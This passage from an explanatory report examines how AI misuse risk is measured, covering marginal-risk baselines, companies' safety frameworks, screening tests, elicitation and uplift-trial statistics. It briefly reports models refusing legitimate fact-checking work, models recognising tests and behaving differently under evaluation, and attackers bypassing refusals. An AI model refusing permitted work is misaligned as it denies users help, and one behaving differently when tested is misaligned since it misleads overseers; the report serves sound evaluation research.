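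The total risk may also grow more slowly than the models' contribution to it. Suppose each release raises the risk by 20% and defenders reduce it by 15% between releases. Each step then multiplies the risk by 1.2 × 0.85 = 1.02, so after five releases it is only about 10% above where it started. If nobody had released the models, the better defences would have cut the risk to 44% of the original. The models still multiply the risk by 2.49, but the better defences offset most of that increase. An assessor who measures against the past therefore has to say whether the comparison uses the defences of that time or today's.

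### Two developers who each point to the other

The same gap can occur without a series of releases. Suppose two companies have equally capable models ready, and an attack causes 10 expected deaths a year with neither model available, 20 with only one, and 21 with both. The second model adds little risk because attackers who want such a model already have the first.

Each company can argue that the other is about to release anyway, so its own model would add only one expected death. Each calculation is correct if the other company does release. But the two releases together add 11 expected deaths, and the companies have counted only two. The other nine would be avoided only if neither company released.

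The argument that a release adds little risk because a rival plans a similar one is weakest when the rival is making the same argument. If each company would hold back given some assurance about the other, neither release is unavoidable. Anthropic defines marginal risk analysis as an argument that takes into account the risks "unavoidably posed by other AI systems". Risks from a rival's published weights fit that definition, but risks from its planned releases might not, because the company citing those plans could have influenced them.

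### Keeping track of the total

One remedy is to fix the baseline at a past date, such as by using the tools available in 2021, so that a rival's release can't make the next model look safer. But this baseline becomes harder to observe every year. Researchers can deny people a chatbot, but they can't easily recreate the websites, software and habits of 2021. If ordinary software has improved since then, the comparison also attributes some of that improvement to the model. Eventually almost every new model may exceed the threshold. That would correctly indicate that AI has changed the situation, but it would no longer help a developer decide which models need the most attention.

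A developer can avoid some of this by reporting the marginal and total risk together. In the five-release example, it would state that the latest model adds 20%, that the models together have multiplied the risk by 2.49, and that, after the improvement in defences, the actual risk is 10% above its original level. Readers could then see both how much one release decision would change the risk and whether the total is acceptable. However, the total is usually harder to estimate.

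Evaluators can also count releases jointly. For one company, this means assessing all its available models as a group. For several companies, it means comparing the world with all their models to the world with none, which gives 11 expected deaths in the two-company case. One fair way to divide responsibility is to average each company's contribution over the possible orders of release. A company adds 10 expected deaths if it releases first and 1 if it releases second, so each is responsible for (10 + 1)/2 = 5.5, and the shares add up to 11. To do this with real models, companies would have to know a good deal about each other's capabilities and safeguards, and they mostly don't.

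The Center for AI Policy suggested that NIST recommend that companies decide what level of risk is unacceptable before they measure it, which would help with any of these methods. A limit of twice the original risk, for example, would rule out the fourth release in the example above, which brings the total to 2.07 times the original. Setting the limit in advance would also make it harder for a company to look at the results and then pick a baseline that makes them acceptable.

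### How companies have written the baseline into policy

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) uses both a fixed baseline and a moving one. The fixed baseline helps the company decide which dangers to track. One of the five criteria is that the harm must be "net new", meaning that the same type of attacker could not cause it at the same scale and cost with existing tools, such as those available in 2021. A harm that only a government could have caused in 2021 would therefore count as net new if a model let a single person cause it.

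The framework's "High" threshold for biological and chemical weapons also compares the model with 2021 tools. A model reaches it by giving a beginner with basic technical training "meaningful counterfactual assistance" in making a known threat, beyond what unlimited use of those tools would provide. The High threshold for cyberattack has no baseline date and refers to removing "existing bottlenecks" to large-scale operations. Read literally, this means a model might not reach the threshold if its predecessor had already removed the bottleneck.

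Rivals' models matter at the next stage, when OpenAI decides whether its safeguards are sufficient. Its internal Safety Advisory Group takes into account the baseline risk from other companies' models that have crossed the same thresholds. A separate clause, headed "Marginal risk", covers a rival that releases a High or Critical system without comparable safeguards. If OpenAI can rigorously confirm this, it may lower its own requirements, but only if it

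- judges that doing so would not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm,
- publicly acknowledges the change, and
- keeps its safeguards more protective than the rival's and shares information to back up that claim.

The last condition keeps OpenAI's safeguards from falling below the rival's but still permits a large reduction. If OpenAI's safeguards stopped 95% of serious misuse attempts and the rival's stopped 50%, a cut to 51% would satisfy it. The judgement about overall risk, which OpenAI makes itself, would have to prevent such a cut. Fortune (2025) reported that the clause had drawn criticism when the framework came out. The requirement to announce any change at least gives outsiders a chance to object.

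OpenAI acknowledged that Meta's February 2025 Frontier AI Framework had partly informed its five criteria. Meta reserved its highest threshold for a model that would "uniquely enable" a catastrophic outcome. This test is hard to meet, because a model that made an attack ten times easier might not qualify if a skilled attacker could manage without it. And if two companies built equally dangerous models, either could argue that its own was not unique. For chemical, biological and similar weapons, Amazon's 2025 framework set a lower threshold of "material uplift" beyond other publicly available research or tools. That baseline changes as each public release adds to the available tools. The September 2025 version of Google DeepMind's framework referred to uplift that leads to additional expected harm on a severe scale. This is closer to the definition of marginal risk, since it concerns the harm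 and not just the help a model gives.

Two companies could use the same baseline, get the same test result and still disagree about whether a model adds too much risk, because their thresholds can be vague. Amazon put no number on "material", and OpenAI put none on "meaningful". Stelling, Murray and colleagues at SaferAI (2025) found similar vagueness across the industry in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*. They scored twelve companies' frameworks against 65 criteria drawn partly from aviation, nuclear power and other dangerous industries. Every company scored below 25% on defining how much risk it would tolerate, and thresholds often relied on words such as "severe" or "acceptable" without measurable conditions.

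### What changed in 2026

Anthropic's earlier policies committed it to bringing the absolute risk from its models down to acceptable levels whatever other developers did. It dropped that commitment when it rewrote the policy in February 2026. Anthropic now separates what it plans to do regardless of its rivals from what it recommends for the whole industry, and it does not promise to follow the recommendations if other developers don't. For known chemical and biological weapons, it plans to keep its safeguards at least as strong as they are now. Under that plan, a rival's careless release would not by itself justify weakening them.

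The new policy also sets rules for using marginal arguments. Anthropic must publish a risk report every three to six months on all its publicly available models, which is a form of joint counting within one company. In the report, Anthropic must analyse the absolute risk that remains after safeguards for each threat. It must also acknowledge when a model poses significant absolute risk, even if the model adds little to the risk from other developers.

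Anthropic must do more if it concludes that the industry-wide risk is high and justifies going ahead partly because its own contribution is small. It must then compare its competitors' capabilities and safeguards with its own, explain how the comparison affected its decision, discuss the benefits of continuing, and report what it has done to warn the public and encourage regulation. If the marginal argument plays a major role, the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, an independent body that can appoint directors, must approve the report in addition to the usual approval by the chief executive and the officer responsible for the policy.

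OpenAI's clause limits how far the company may lower its safeguards, while Anthropic's sets rules for how it may make and approve a marginal-risk argument. Anthropic's marginal-risk provisions don't require its safeguards to remain better than a rival's. An appendix commits it to match or exceed its competitors' reduction of risk, but only for models that can automate AI research or dramatically speed it up, and only if all the relevant competitors can make a strong case that catastrophic risk is contained. The appendix also requires Anthropic to delay such a model, if necessary, when it has a clear lead and therefore no equal competitor to compare itself with.

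OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, published in May 2026 to explain how the company complies with new laws in California and the European Union, keeps the 2021 baseline for biological and chemical weapons. However, its lowest tier for these weapons covers models with minimal advantage over public information or search engines, without specifying a date for either. A model could therefore fit two tiers at once if it offered little beyond a 2026 search engine but helped a beginner far more than the tools of 2021 did.

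According to Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026), OpenAI was rewriting its Preparedness Framework in August. The company was still applying the framework's thresholds on 1 September, when its *Path to Astra* announced the first model to reach the "Critical" level for cyberattack. That level depends on what a model can do, such as finding and exploiting unknown flaws in many well-protected systems without step-by-step human guidance, and not on how it compares with other tools. An equally capable rival would therefore not have changed Astra's rating, although the marginal-risk clause could in principle have changed the safeguards Astra needed.

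### Should marginal risk decide?

The most practical argument for judging models by marginal risk is that holding back a model prevents nothing if its equal is freely available. The public loses the benefits, and attackers use the other model. This argument clearly holds for an identical copy of weights that people can already download, but less clearly for a different model with the same abilities. Suppose the open-weight model in the invoice example were exactly as good as the new one, at 12%. The quarter of amateurs who would have downloaded it gain nothing from the new release. But if the new model is easier to use and attracts the 70% who would otherwise have relied on web search, average success still rises by 0.70 × 8 = 5.6 percentage points. Before accepting that a release changes nothing, one would want evidence that the new model is no more capable than the existing one and that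 it won't attract attackers who would not have used the existing one.

Anthropic argues more broadly that if a careful developer stops while others continue, the developers with the weakest protections set the pace and the careful one loses its ability to do safety research. Anthropic has a commercial interest in that conclusion, as any developer would, but this does not make it false. The argument does need evidence that the careful developer's continued presence makes the others safer, and the required discussion of benefits could include it.

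Before Anthropic's rewrite, Stelling and colleagues warned that several companies measure risk relative to competitors, which could allow standards to weaken collectively over time. GovAI, an AI governance research organisation, had a similar concern in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, that other companies would use the rewrite as an excuse to weaken their own commitments. On balance, though, GovAI preferred honesty about a company's constraints to promises the company would not keep. That seems reasonable if the company would have broken the promise. But a promise can also influence what a company does, and once the company withdraws it, nobody can find out whether the company would have kept it.

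In comments on the first draft of the U.S. AI Safety Institute's guidelines, Schuett, Williams and colleagues at GovAI advised against deciding on deployment by comparing estimated risk with a risk threshold. They wanted the guidelines to also allow thresholds based on capabilities and adequate safeguards. A capability threshold can avoid the moving baseline if it describes an ability in absolute terms, as OpenAI's Critical level for cyberattack does. However, it may restrict a model whose abilities are dangerous but already widespread.

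How far to rely on marginal risk also depends on who is deciding. In the two-company example, a company that can't influence its rival and is sure the rival will release is right to count one additional death from its own release. A regulator with authority over both companies could prevent both releases, so it should count 11. If a company tells the regulator that its model adds only one death, the figure is accurate, but it assumes that the rival will release, which the regulator could prevent.

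## Screening tests and what they can rule out

The most direct way to find out what a new model can do is to give it to people and measure how much more they achieve with it, but that is slow and expensive. SecureBio's *The Role of Evals in the Biorisk Evidence Hierarchy* put the cost of a properly sized laboratory trial at millions of dollars. Developing a set of test questions costs tens to hundreds of thousands, and running it on another model costs a fraction of that.

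Developers therefore usually start with cheap tests. The U.S. AI Safety Institute suggested using automated or otherwise inexpensive tests to look for signs that a model lacks a dangerous ability. If the results are inconclusive or suggest a danger, the developer runs more expensive and more precise tests.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that 100 out of 1,000 models are dangerous. A screening test gives a high score to 95 of the dangerous models and to 360 of the 900 harmless ones. Of the 545 models with low scores, only 5 are dangerous, or about 1%. Of the 455 with high scores, 95 are dangerous, or about 21%. A low score is therefore quite reassuring, but most models with high scores are also harmless, and identifying them takes a better test.

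Missing a dangerous model could lead to an epidemic, while a false alarm leads to an unnecessary trial. As SecureBio argued, the first mistake is much worse, so it makes sense to set the passing mark where almost no dangerous model gets through, even if that means many false alarms.

A model that fails every task in a screening test may still succeed occasionally. If it succeeds at a type of task 10% of the time, it has about a 4% chance of failing 30 such tasks in a row. To rule out a success rate above about 1% with similar confidence, a tester would need to see roughly 300 failures in a row.

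### The kinds of test

Question sets take the least work to run of any screening test. They typically contain hundreds or thousands of questions, and a computer can mark multiple-choice answers instantly. Models can sometimes find the right choice by eliminating implausible ones, so the institute recommended writing plausible wrong answers and running small comparisons with open-ended versions. Open-ended questions are closer to real use but harder to mark. Experts can grade the answers using a written scale. Another model can also grade them, but testers should then check a sample of its grades against human judgement.

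A difficult test question may be irrelevant to misuse. Ho and Berg (2025), in *Do the biorisk evaluations of AI labs actually measure the risk*, gave the example of a test in which models had to find errors that the designers had inserted into published laboratory procedures, a task an attacker could avoid by looking up the correct procedure.

Testers can also let the model use tools. In pilot studies by the American and British AI safety institutes, models did better on questions about DNA and protein sequences when they could run code and use biology software. A test without those tools would have understated what a person could get from the models.

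Tests in a computer environment give the model a task, such as breaking into a practice server and retrieving a hidden piece of text. The result is easy to check, but a model can sometimes succeed by a shortcut, such as finding a solution file the testers left behind. Newer tests also simulate physical work. *Biosecurity Evals in the GPT-6.2 System Card* (Turner, 2026) describes one in which OpenAI's model had to modify the DNA of three harmless organisms in a simulated laboratory.

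Finally, experts can probe the model themselves. A virologist might question it as an attacker would, ask follow-up questions and judge whether its answers would work. This can reveal dangers that nobody thought to include in a question set. But the result depends heavily on the expert, so the institute recommended consistent grading criteria and different expert teams for different routes to harm.

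### How closely a test matches the harm

The institute distinguished five relations between a test and the harmful task.

| Relation | Example | What testers can infer |
|---|---|---|
| Close match | An authorised attempt to break into a real computer system | How well the model would do at the harmful task itself |
| Safe stand-in | Making a harmless virus with technical properties similar to a dangerous one | Nearly as much, if experts agree that both tasks require the same abilities |
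| Subtask | One particularly difficult step of a laboratory procedure | A low score strongly suggests that the model would fail at the whole task |
| Similar skills | Helping with ordinary work in a biology laboratory | Depends on the similarity; a distant relation supports only a rough, cautious limit |
| Simpler task | Finding security flaws in short pieces of code | A low score is evidence of low risk; a high score shows little |

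The last row works like an arithmetic test for accountants. Someone who can't add two-digit numbers can't do a company's accounts, but many people who pass the test can't either. Ho and Berg reached the same conclusion about biology question sets. They considered a poor score a good sign that a model adds minimal risk, but a good score "highly ambiguous".

Simpler tasks are cheap and safe to test, but they have become less useful because leading models often match human experts on them, and a test that every new model passes can't rule anything out. The institute made an exception for some computer-based design work in chemistry and biology.

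A low score on one step is also less reassuring when a person does part of the work. It suggests the model can't complete the attack alone, but the attacker may not need help with that step. In the earlier four-step example, better help with the second step doubled the attacker's chance of success even though the third step remained just as hard. To rule out uplift, a developer would need low scores on every step where help could matter.

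### Comparing a new model with a released one

Developers can sometimes avoid a new laboratory trial by using a comparison model, an already released model with a known record. The institute illustrated the method with models A and B. In outline:

1. Researchers run a laboratory trial and measure how much model A helps people.
2. Testers give A a set of questions about solving laboratory problems.
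3. The developer of model B gives B the same questions.
4. If B scores much lower, the developer infers that B would help people less than A did.

In the institute's example, the trial had found that A provided "sufficient uplift for viral synthesis", and the developer of B concluded from B's lower score that its risk was manageable. That doesn't follow, because B could be considerably less capable than A and still be dangerous. If A raised beginners' success rate from 5% to 25%, for example, a model with half that effect would still raise it to 15%, three times the baseline. The inference would be sound if A had raised success only from 5% to 6% and researchers had good reason to consider that increase tolerable.

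The comparison also assumes that models with higher question scores give more practical help. B might score lower than A on virology questions but be better at interpreting a photograph of a failed experiment, or at explaining the next step to a beginner. One trial of one model can't show how closely scores and uplift are related, because it gives only one score and one measurement of uplift.

SecureBio proposed looking for "correlates of uplift", by analogy with the easily measured immune responses that vaccine researchers use to estimate protection. Researchers would record how participants used model A in a trial, find the points where its advice failed, and check whether a cheap test detects the same failures. They could then give that test to model B. This seems a promising way to get more out of expensive trials, but researchers would need several trials with different models to establish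 that the correlation holds.

If a newer model B scores higher than model A on a screening test, a reassuring trial of A no longer applies to B. This will happen often, since new models are usually more capable than old ones.

Developers can also use the real-world record of the comparison model, A. The institute advised giving priority to models that many people have used and studied. A clean record is encouraging, but it may partly reflect A's safeguards or misuse that nobody noticed. It would be weak evidence about model B if B were open-weight and its users could remove the safeguards.

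### Getting the model's best performance

All these inferences depend on how hard the testers tried to get the model's best performance. This effort is called elicitation, and it can include rewriting prompts, adding tools, allowing more attempts or training the model further. *The PPOu Framework* (Goldstein and Sastry, 2024) describes a "capability elicitation problem", in which testers can't easily tell whether a model failed because it lacks the ability or because they haven't found the right way to ask. The paper cites a study in which adding "Take a deep breath" to a request improved performance.

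An attacker may have more time to experiment than the testers had, and repeated attempts raise the chance of success. A model that scores 10% with one attempt has an 88% chance of producing at least one correct solution in 20. The attacker still has to recognise that solution, which is easy for a program they can run and much harder for a laboratory procedure.

In the screening example, the test missed 5 of the 100 dangerous models. If weak elicitation made it miss 30, and the harmless models' scores stayed the same, the share of low-scoring models that are dangerous would rise from about 1% to 5%. The developer would not notice, because the extra misses would look like ordinary low scores.

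Refusals cause a similar error. When Turner tried to use AI agents to check the facts in *AI Biosecurity Benchmarks and Real-World Risk*, a review of the field, nearly every model refused. Those models may well have been able to do the work. A test that counts refusals as failures therefore understates what a model can do for an attacker who gets round its safeguards. One remedy is to train the model further on the task. If it still fails, Goldstein and Sastry reasoned, the ordinary version is unlikely to succeed. But this training can produce a more dangerous model, which the developer then has to protect.

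Testers can also overestimate what a model can do by tuning their prompts to one set of questions. *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (NAAIMES, 2026), a guide from an international network of nine countries and the European Union, recommends splitting the questions into three groups. Testers explore with a handful, refine their methods on 70–80%, and report results only from the remaining 20–30%, which they have not seen.

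Even careful testers may put in less effort than a determined attacker, and users keep finding better ways to draw out a model's abilities after release. The institute advised developers to allow for that gap when interpreting results. Goldstein and Sastry suggested adding a safety margin by counting a model that comes close to a dangerous ability as plausibly having it. They also saw a conflict of interest, because AI companies may be the best at elicitation but have a commercial reason not to test too thoroughly. Sastry worked at OpenAI, so this criticism came partly from inside the industry.

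### Leaked questions and saturated tests

A model may score well because its training data contained the questions and answers. In a screening test, this mostly causes false alarms. In a comparison between models, it can cause false reassurance. If the questions were in model A's training data but not model B's, B will look weaker than A even when it is just as capable.

Keeping the questions private helps, although outsiders then can't examine them. OpenAI went further with Bio-Probe, one of the tests Turner described, by using 21 unpublished experimental results from seven academics. The model estimates the probability that an experiment supported a hypothesis. Its training data is unlikely to contain the answers, but 21 is a small sample. If each result were a yes or no, random guessing would get at least 14 right about 9% of the time.

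A test is saturated when many models score near the maximum, so it no longer distinguishes between them. The overall score can then hide important progress. Suppose a test has 90 easy questions and 10 hard ones. An older model answers all the easy questions and one hard one, for a score of 91%, while a newer model answers all the easy ones and six hard ones, for 96%. The overall score has risen by only five points, but the score on the hard questions has risen from 10% to 60%.

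*Interpreting Dual-Use Biology Benchmarks for Frontier AI* (Ellison, Lee and colleagues, 2026) looked for this pattern with item response theory, a statistical method that estimates how difficult each question is and how well it separates stronger from weaker models. The study found that many tasks no longer provided useful information, but a set of hard ones still did. Recent gains were concentrated in difficult tasks that are thought to matter for real-world risk, so a developer that reports only average scores could miss them.

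The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) says that models are getting better at recognising tests and may behave differently in them than in ordinary use.

### From a score to an estimate of risk

*AI Biosecurity Benchmarks and Real-World Risk* (Turner, 2026) reviews what biosecurity tests of AI models measure, how far those measurements are from an estimate of real-world risk, and what work remains. It draws on hundreds of papers on question sets, trials with people, DNA-order screening and safeguards. The connection between test scores and real risk is weak at an early step, because accuracy on written or computer-based tasks may not predict success in a complete laboratory process (*Artificial intelligence and biosecurity*, 2026). Even a reliable prediction of laboratory success would not account for how many people would try or what would stop them.

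Goldstein and Sastry's framework separates three questions that people often run together when they discuss a test result. "PPOu" stands for plausibility, performance and observed use:

- **Plausibility:** can the system do the harmful task at all? Experts usually investigate this by probing it, and one success may be enough.
- **Performance:** how well, reliably and cheaply does it do the task, and is it better than the alternatives? Researchers use question sets, experiments and cost estimates.
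- **Observed use:** do people actually use it for this purpose? The evidence comes from company monitoring, investigations and records of incidents.

Students at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology got a chatbot to suggest four pathogens that could cause a pandemic and explain how to make them. The exercise drew policymakers' attention in 2023. It showed that a chatbot could plausibly help someone cause harm, but it didn't compare the chatbot with a search engine, so it provided little evidence of how much a chatbot would improve that person's performance.

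Good performance doesn't show how people will use a system either. In the 1980s, American officials worried that publishing encryption source code would help the Soviet Union break into US networks. According to Goldstein and Sastry, the threat that emerged was criminals using encryption to hide their activities. An accurate test of whether the code helped Soviet spies could still have missed the main problem, because the testers would have chosen the wrong attacker and use.

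## Running an uplift trial

When screening tests can't rule out a danger, a developer can measure uplift directly. Researchers give the model to one group of people, withhold it from a similar group, set both the same task, and compare the results. Medical researchers have tested drugs this way for decades. But people in the control group can get hold of a chatbot much more easily than an experimental drug, and the volunteers won't be real attackers.

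### From the question to the result

Researchers must first state exactly what they want to estimate. A developer that wants to know whether its model helps amateurs break into company networks could measure how much two weeks' access to the model changes the share of untrained adults who get into a practice network, compared with web search and free security software. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026), a set of 33 recommendations, includes a template for stating results in the same form. A claim that doesn't fit the template, perhaps because it omits the population or the comparison, probably goes further than the evidence.

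The participants should resemble the attacker in the threat profile, but researchers usually have to settle for students or professionals. In *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, the laboratory trial whose results most forecasters overestimated, Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) recruited 153 people with at most two weeks' hands-on experience of the main techniques. Their inexperience fits the profile of a beginner, but 81% were undergraduates, all had to be free for four hours every weekday for eight weeks, and none risked prison as an attacker would. For tests of safeguards, the U.S. AI Safety Institute advised developers whose testers have less skill or time than the attacker to make the task easier, for instance by dividing it into pieces. Researchers could do the same in an uplift trial if both groups get the easier task.

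Random assignment keeps the groups comparable. If participants chose for themselves, the keenest and most technically able might choose the model, and their success would look like uplift. In a small trial, one group can still get most of the skilled people by chance, so the 2026 guidelines advise researchers to measure participants' experience with the subject and with AI beforehand, then randomise separately within each level of experience. In the laboratory trial, an independent statistician assigned the groups using a public source of random numbers and a time fixed in advance, so outsiders could check that nobody had chosen who went into which group.

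The control group should have whatever the attacker would have without the model, and the treated group should have the same plus the model. Hong and colleagues gave everyone a locked-down laptop with search engines, video sites and online textbooks. They blocked email and messaging, and let participants read discussion forums but not post on them. This kept out helpers whom the researchers couldn't observe. But some attackers can ask a knowledgeable friend, and the trial could overstate how much a model would help them.

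*Evaluating Human-AI Safety* (Vaccaro, Song et al., 2026) recommends a third condition in which the model does the task by itself. If the model alone gets into 30% of the practice networks and amateurs using it get into only 10%, the amateurs are lowering its success rate. An attacker who let the model run by itself could do better than the treated group did.

A trial's time limit can hide an effect if it is too short or too long. If the model cuts a six-week job to two weeks, everybody will fail in a one-week trial, and everybody may succeed in an eight-week trial. Recording when each person succeeds helps when the limit is too long. Each of the laboratory participants had 39 sessions, or 156 hours in total, and most still didn't finish the main tasks.

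Participants also need to know how to use the model. Hong and colleagues gave all participants four hours of training in using chatbots before assigning them to groups. If only the treated group had been trained, the effect of the model could not have been separated from the effect of the training. Four hours may still be too little. Individual use ranged from almost nothing to 1.4 million tokens (fragments of text) over the eight weeks, and 40% of the treated group never uploaded an image for the model to interpret.

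Researchers should choose one main outcome in advance and, where possible, measure it physically. An instrument reading leaves less room for opinion than an expert's score for a written plan. Graders shouldn't know which group produced the work, because expecting AI to help could influence their marks. In the laboratory trial, two coordinators collected the samples under coded names and shuffled the groups' samples together before anyone assessed them. Written work is harder to disguise, since a grader may recognise a chatbot's prose. *STREAM (ChemBio)* (McCaslin et al., 2025), a reporting standard for chemical and biological tests of AI models, asks developers to publish how well human graders agreed with one another.

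Researchers register the trial's plan before they start, so that they can't try several outcomes and report the most convenient one. They may still have to change the plan. Hong and colleagues lowered the pass mark for one task after the trial ended but before they knew which participants had used the model, and they disclosed the change. McCaslin and colleagues also want developers to state which results would have changed their conclusion, and whether they recorded this beforehand. A public plan could reveal how to misuse a model, so Vaccaro and colleagues propose that government AI safety institutes keep a secure register and review the methods before data collection begins.

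### Safeguards off or on

A trial run with the model's safeguards on estimates how much help people like the participants would get from the product as released. If the safeguards are turned off, it estimates how much the model could help someone who has got past its refusals and filters, stolen its weights, or stripped the safeguards from an open-weight version.

Suppose 5% of the control group succeed, compared with 15% of participants using the model without safeguards and 6% of those using it with safeguards. The safeguards have removed nine of the ten percentage points of uplift, but only for attackers no better at defeating them than these participants. If someone then publishes a reliable way to bypass the refusals, 15% becomes the better estimate of the success rate. A developer deciding how strong its safeguards must be needs to know the uplift without them. To estimate residual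 risk, it also needs to know the uplift with safeguards and have evidence about how often attackers bypass them.

McCaslin and colleagues recommend testing a model both with and without safeguards, because results without them aren't automatically an upper limit. Versions with safeguards have sometimes scored higher on tests, possibly because retraining a model to stop refusing can damage its abilities.

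### How many people a trial needs

Statistical power is the chance that a trial will produce a statistically significant result if the model really has an effect of a given size. Suppose 5% of people succeed without the model and 10% with it. Researchers want 80% power, and they use a one-sided 5% test, meaning that a useless model would appear to help no more than 5% of the time. The usual approximation for the number of people in each group is

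n = (z₁ + z₂)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₂ − p₁)².

Here p₁ and p₂ are the two success rates, z₁ is 1.645 for the 5% test, and z₂ is 0.842 for 80% power. This gives

n = 6.18 × (0.0475 + 0.09) / 0.05² ≈ 340.

The trial therefore needs about 680 people. With 75 per group, its power would be about 30%, so it would miss a real doubling about 70% of the time. Small effects need such large trials because the formula for sample size divides by the square of the difference between the rates.

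*RCTs for Frontier AI Governance* (Paskov, Wei and colleagues, 2026) reports interviews with 16 people who had run uplift studies. The studies the interviewees discussed, which covered education and law as well as misuse, had a median of 110 participants. A trial that split 110 people into two equal groups would have about a one-in-four chance of detecting the doubling.

Evaluations of harmful tasks have often been even smaller. Vaccaro and colleagues reviewed nine public ones, mostly by AI companies. Four didn't report how many people took part, and only one shared its data. Among those that reported group sizes, the largest group had 25 people and one had eight. Scores on a scale carry more information than success or failure, but with eight people per group, even an improvement of half a standard deviation (a fairly large effect) would reach significance only about a quarter of the time.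 Vaccaro and colleagues also criticised missing control conditions, without which nobody can calculate uplift.

The two methodological papers of 2026 disagree about which mistake to guard against. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* calls for a significance threshold of 0.5% for new claims about AI's effects, because a false finding in a young field can set a bad precedent. Vaccaro and colleagues keep the threshold at 5% and ask for 95% power, because overlooking a dangerous model costs more than a false alarm. The choice makes a large difference:

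| True success rates | One-sided test | Power | People per group |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% and 10% | 5% | 80% | 340 |
| 5% and 10% | 5% | 95% | 595 |
| 5% and 10% | 0.5% | 80% | 640 |
| 5% and 10% | 0.5% | 95% | 980 |
| 5% and 25% | 5% | 95% | 65 |

For misuse, Vaccaro and colleagues have the better argument. A 0.5% threshold would cut the power of the 75-per-group trial from about 30% to 8%, and a developer could then present nearly any dangerous model as having no significant effect. The stricter threshold makes more sense for someone claiming that AI raises productivity. Vaccaro and colleagues also suggest sizing a trial to detect the smallest effect that would be a safety concern, such as a fivefold increase. The last row shows how few people that takes, but a trial of that size would usually miss a doubling, which could matter a great deal for a common crime.

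Planners can also misjudge the success rates. Hong and colleagues expected 18.8% of the control group and 40.4% of the treated group to complete the main tasks, which would have given 90% power with 75 people per group. The tasks turned out to be much harder than experts and pilot tests had suggested. Only 6.6% of the control group completed them, and at that rate the trial had about 36% power to detect a doubling of the odds of success. A larger pilot might have revealed this.

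### Reading a null result

Four of the nine evaluations in the review reported only that a difference was not significant and gave no figures. That is weak reassurance, because such a result can come from a harmless model or from a trial too small to detect a harmful one. Readers need the confidence interval, which is the range of effects reasonably compatible with the data. In the laboratory trial, the 95% interval for the ratio of success rates ran from 0.24 to 2.62. The model might have cut the success rate by about three-quarters or raised it from 6.6% to about 17%, if we treat the control group's 6.6% as exact.

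For safety, the upper end of the confidence interval matters most. Two invented trials show why. In the first, 4 of 75 people succeed without the model and 6 of 75 with it. In the second, 40 of 750 succeed without it and 60 of 750 with it. Both show an increase of 2.7 percentage points. Only the large trial's increase is statistically significant, because its interval runs from 0.1 to 5.2 points, while the small trial's runs from −5.3 to 10.6. Yet the large trial is more reassuring, because it practically rules out a rise of ten points and the small one doesn't.

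Vaccaro and colleagues recommend equivalence testing after a non-significant result. Researchers decide beforehand how large an effect they would tolerate, and claim safety only if the data rule out anything larger. If the baseline success rate is 5% and the model makes no difference, ruling out a five-percentage-point rise with 80% power takes about 235 people per group, and ruling out a two-point rise takes about 1,470. Researchers should base the tolerable rise on the threat profile, since a two-point rise that would otherwise be serious could be trivial if the plan almost always fails at a later stage.

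A null result on one pathway also doesn't rule out uplift on the others, as one of the specialists whom Paskov and colleagues interviewed warned.

### When the control group uses AI anyway

Participants in a control group can often open a chatbot on their own phones. If a fifth of them do so, and benefit as much as the treated group, the control group's success rate in the main example becomes

0.8 × 5% + 0.2 × 10% = 6%.

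If a fifth of the control group uses the model and everyone in the treated group does, the measured difference falls from five points to four. With 340 people per group, the trial's power then falls from 80% to about 61%, and restoring it would take roughly 565 people per group. Treated participants who don't use the model also reduce the measured difference. If everyone who uses the model gains equally, the measured difference is the true one multiplied by the difference between the share of the treated group who use it and the share of the control group who do.

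If the most determined participants cheat, dropping them from the analysis leaves a weaker control group and exaggerates uplift. The 2026 guidelines recommend keeping everyone in their assigned group for the main analysis, then estimating the effect on people who followed the rules as a check. In the example, dividing the four-point difference by 0.8 recovers the original five points, provided the researchers know how many people cheated and how much it helped them.

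The specialists in Paskov and colleagues' study suggested locking devices, scheduling the two groups separately, and letting participants admit to cheating at the end without penalty. A bonus for success makes participants try harder, as a real attacker would, but also gives the control group a reason to cheat. Hong and colleagues blocked chatbots on the study's devices and network, but 4 of the 76 people in the control group later admitted in a survey to using them occasionally. If everyone who used a chatbot admitted it, this use could have hidden only about a twentieth of any effect.

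### Averages, partial progress and ratios

A trial's average result can hide large gains by the few participants who matter most. Suppose a model raises two participants in a group of 100 from 30 points to 90 on a test and does nothing for the rest. The group's average rises by only 1.2 points, although two people may now be able to do something dangerous. Publishing every participant's result, or at least the highest scores, would reveal this. But a small trial may not include anyone who would gain this much. If 1 person in 100 could succeed with the model, there is a 47% chance that a group of 75 includes no such person.

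When few people finish, researchers can learn more by recording how far each person got. Hong and colleagues divided four tasks into 22 steps and found that participants with the model had a higher completion rate on 21 of them. These results are weaker evidence than 21 independent results would be, because anyone who reaches a late step has usually passed the earlier ones. Early progress may also add little risk if nearly everyone fails at the same later step. Partial progress is most useful as a warning that more time or a slightly better model might lead to completed attacks.

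Vaccaro and colleagues propose the ratio of performance with the model to performance without it as the main measure of uplift. This ratio is easy to understand, but, as with the chains of steps earlier, a large ratio can mean a small absolute gain. A rise in the success rate from 0.1% to 0.5% is a fivefold increase, yet it adds far fewer successes than a rise from 40% to 60%. If more than 20% of people already succeed without the model, a fivefold increase is impossible, so the easier crimes could never reach a threshold of five.

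If some people succeed with the model and nobody succeeds without it, the ratio of success rates is infinite. Vaccaro and colleagues treat this as a sign that the model has given people a new ability and deserves the highest scrutiny. In a small trial, however, the result may be due to chance. One success among 75 treated people and none among 75 controls gives an infinite ratio, but if the model had no effect, the success was equally likely to occur in either group. Ratios of scores also depend on the marking scheme. A rise from 20 to 40 points is a doubling, but if graders gave everyone 20 extra points, the same improvement would be a rise from 40 to 60, or 50%. Reports should therefore give both groups' results, so that readers can calculate the absolute and relative changes.

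### Participants who know their group

Researchers can keep graders from knowing which group each participant was in, but participants know whether they are talking to a chatbot. Those with the model may try harder because they expect to do well. Those without it may give up, which exaggerates the measured uplift, or work harder to prove they can do without it, which understates the uplift.

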